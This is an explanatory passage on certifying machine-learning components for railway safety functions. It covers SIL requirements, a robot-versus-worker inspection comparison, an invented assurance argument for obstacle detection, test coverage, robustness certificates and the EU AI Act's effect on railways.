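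The robot is neither signalling equipment nor part of a train, so EN 50716 does not strictly apply to it. DB Fernverkehr's safety department wants to base the requirements on that standard anyway, because the robot works like a sensor that checks the train at fixed intervals. The vendor would have to meet the standard's rules for the function's SIL and have an independent assessor check the development.

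For the model itself, Walter and Hegemann propose a shadow experiment, in which the robot and a maintenance worker inspect the same trains for a fixed period. The robot should do at least as well as the worker, but it is not obvious how to compare them. Suppose that, of 1,000 defects, the worker misses 20 and the robot misses 15, including three that both miss. The robot misses fewer overall, but it misses 12 that the worker found. Walter and Hegemann leave open whether the 17 defects that only the robot found can make up for those 12, and suggest that one might allow this only between functions with the same SIL. It seems reasonable to be at least that strict, since finding a loose cover does not make up for missing a cracked brake part.

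### One branch for the freight train

A TFFR can be part of such an argument. Here is an invented branch for the freight train, with the target at the top and each part of it further down:

1. Obstacle detection fails dangerously at most 10^-7 times per hour on the specified lines.
   - Hardware failures account for at most 5 × 10^-9 per hour. The evidence is the failure analysis and the fault injection tests.
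   - Use outside the intended conditions accounts for at most 5 × 10^-9 per hour. The evidence is weather records and tests of the visibility monitor.
   - Misses on intact hardware, within the intended conditions, account for at most 9 × 10^-8 per hour. This claim rests on three others:
     - The train meets at most one obstacle in 10,000 hours, according to the operator's records.
     - The network misses at most nine obstacles in 10,000, according to a test with about 3,300 encounters and no misses.
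     - The test encounters represent the lines, have correct labels and played no part in training, according to the sampling plan and the data records.

The last claim has no failure rate, but the test result means little without that claim. Most of the published requirements for the inspection robot are of this kind. For instance, Walter and Hegemann want qualified maintenance staff to label the images, and would let them answer "uncertain". If the developers use artificial images for both training and testing, they should make the two sets with different techniques. Otherwise, the model might do well in the test because it has learned how the images were produced.

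Showing that the test covers the intended conditions is difficult because they can combine in so many ways. Six conditions, such as weather and the type of obstacle, with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations. Walter and Hegemann suggest testing every pair of values at least once, which takes as few as 25 tests here. This finds faults efficiently, since case studies have traced many software failures to one or two conditions. But even if the 25 tests were a random sample, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the network misses less than about 11% of obstacles.

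Thomas and Conrad describe another way to divide the conditions, into many small "micro" domains, each with its own requirements and tests. One might be a person on straight track at night in light rain. They think this and other measures could bring a learned component to basic integrity, or perhaps to the first safety integrity level. For higher levels, they rely on the architecture, for example a checker.

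Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest a mathematical certificate as further evidence. For a given image x, the certificate is a number c that guarantees:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than c

Here f is the network's output. The certificate guarantees that small amounts of noise in the image will not change this output, whether the network has detected a tree or missed it. The certificate therefore supports a claim about the effect of camera noise, but not about how many trees the network detects.

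Even a complete argument can be wrong, and Thomas and Conrad recommend tracking the uncertainty in each part. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the freight train's argument is sound, and thinks the failure rate would be 10^-5 per hour if it is unsound. The expected rate is then 0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-5, or about 1.1 × 10^-6 per hour. This is 11 times the target of 10^-7, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the argument is unsound.

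### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway applications to be in this class and so to need transparency, traceability and human oversight.

The Act applies to trains indirectly. The version adopted in 2024 exempts products covered by the railway interoperability directive from most of its direct duties. A learned safety component in a train can still count as high-risk, but the supplier follows railway rules, and the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes those rules. The "Omnibus" amendment, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

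The Act sets no failure rate. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare, but does not specify what level would be appropriate for an obstacle detector. Walter and Hegemann found the Act too general to guide their engineering. When they wrote, there was no agreement on whether their inspection robot was a high-risk system. They had already included the requirements for high-risk systems among their own, so the classification would have made little difference to the design.

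### Has anyone approved a learned model?

No learned model is known to have sole responsibility for a SIL-rated railway function. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom write that railways currently use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical. Meller and colleagues found no product for fully automatic operation on open main lines. Alstom and Siemens would have good commercial reasons to announce an approval if they had one, so their statements are fairly strong evidence that none exists, at least in Europe.

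Driverless metros have operated since the 1980s, but Boucault and colleagues explain that they depend on special equipment on both the train and the track. A driverless train on an ordinary line would have to read the existing signals with its own cameras, so its designers turn to machine learning.

Learned models already help with maintenance. Walter and Hegemann mention a Swiss train that uses cameras and AI to look for damaged rails, but they do not consider its reliability proven well enough to replace manual inspection. EPSF warns that even this kind of assistant can be dangerous, because people can question a false warning but get no warning to question when the model misses a crack.
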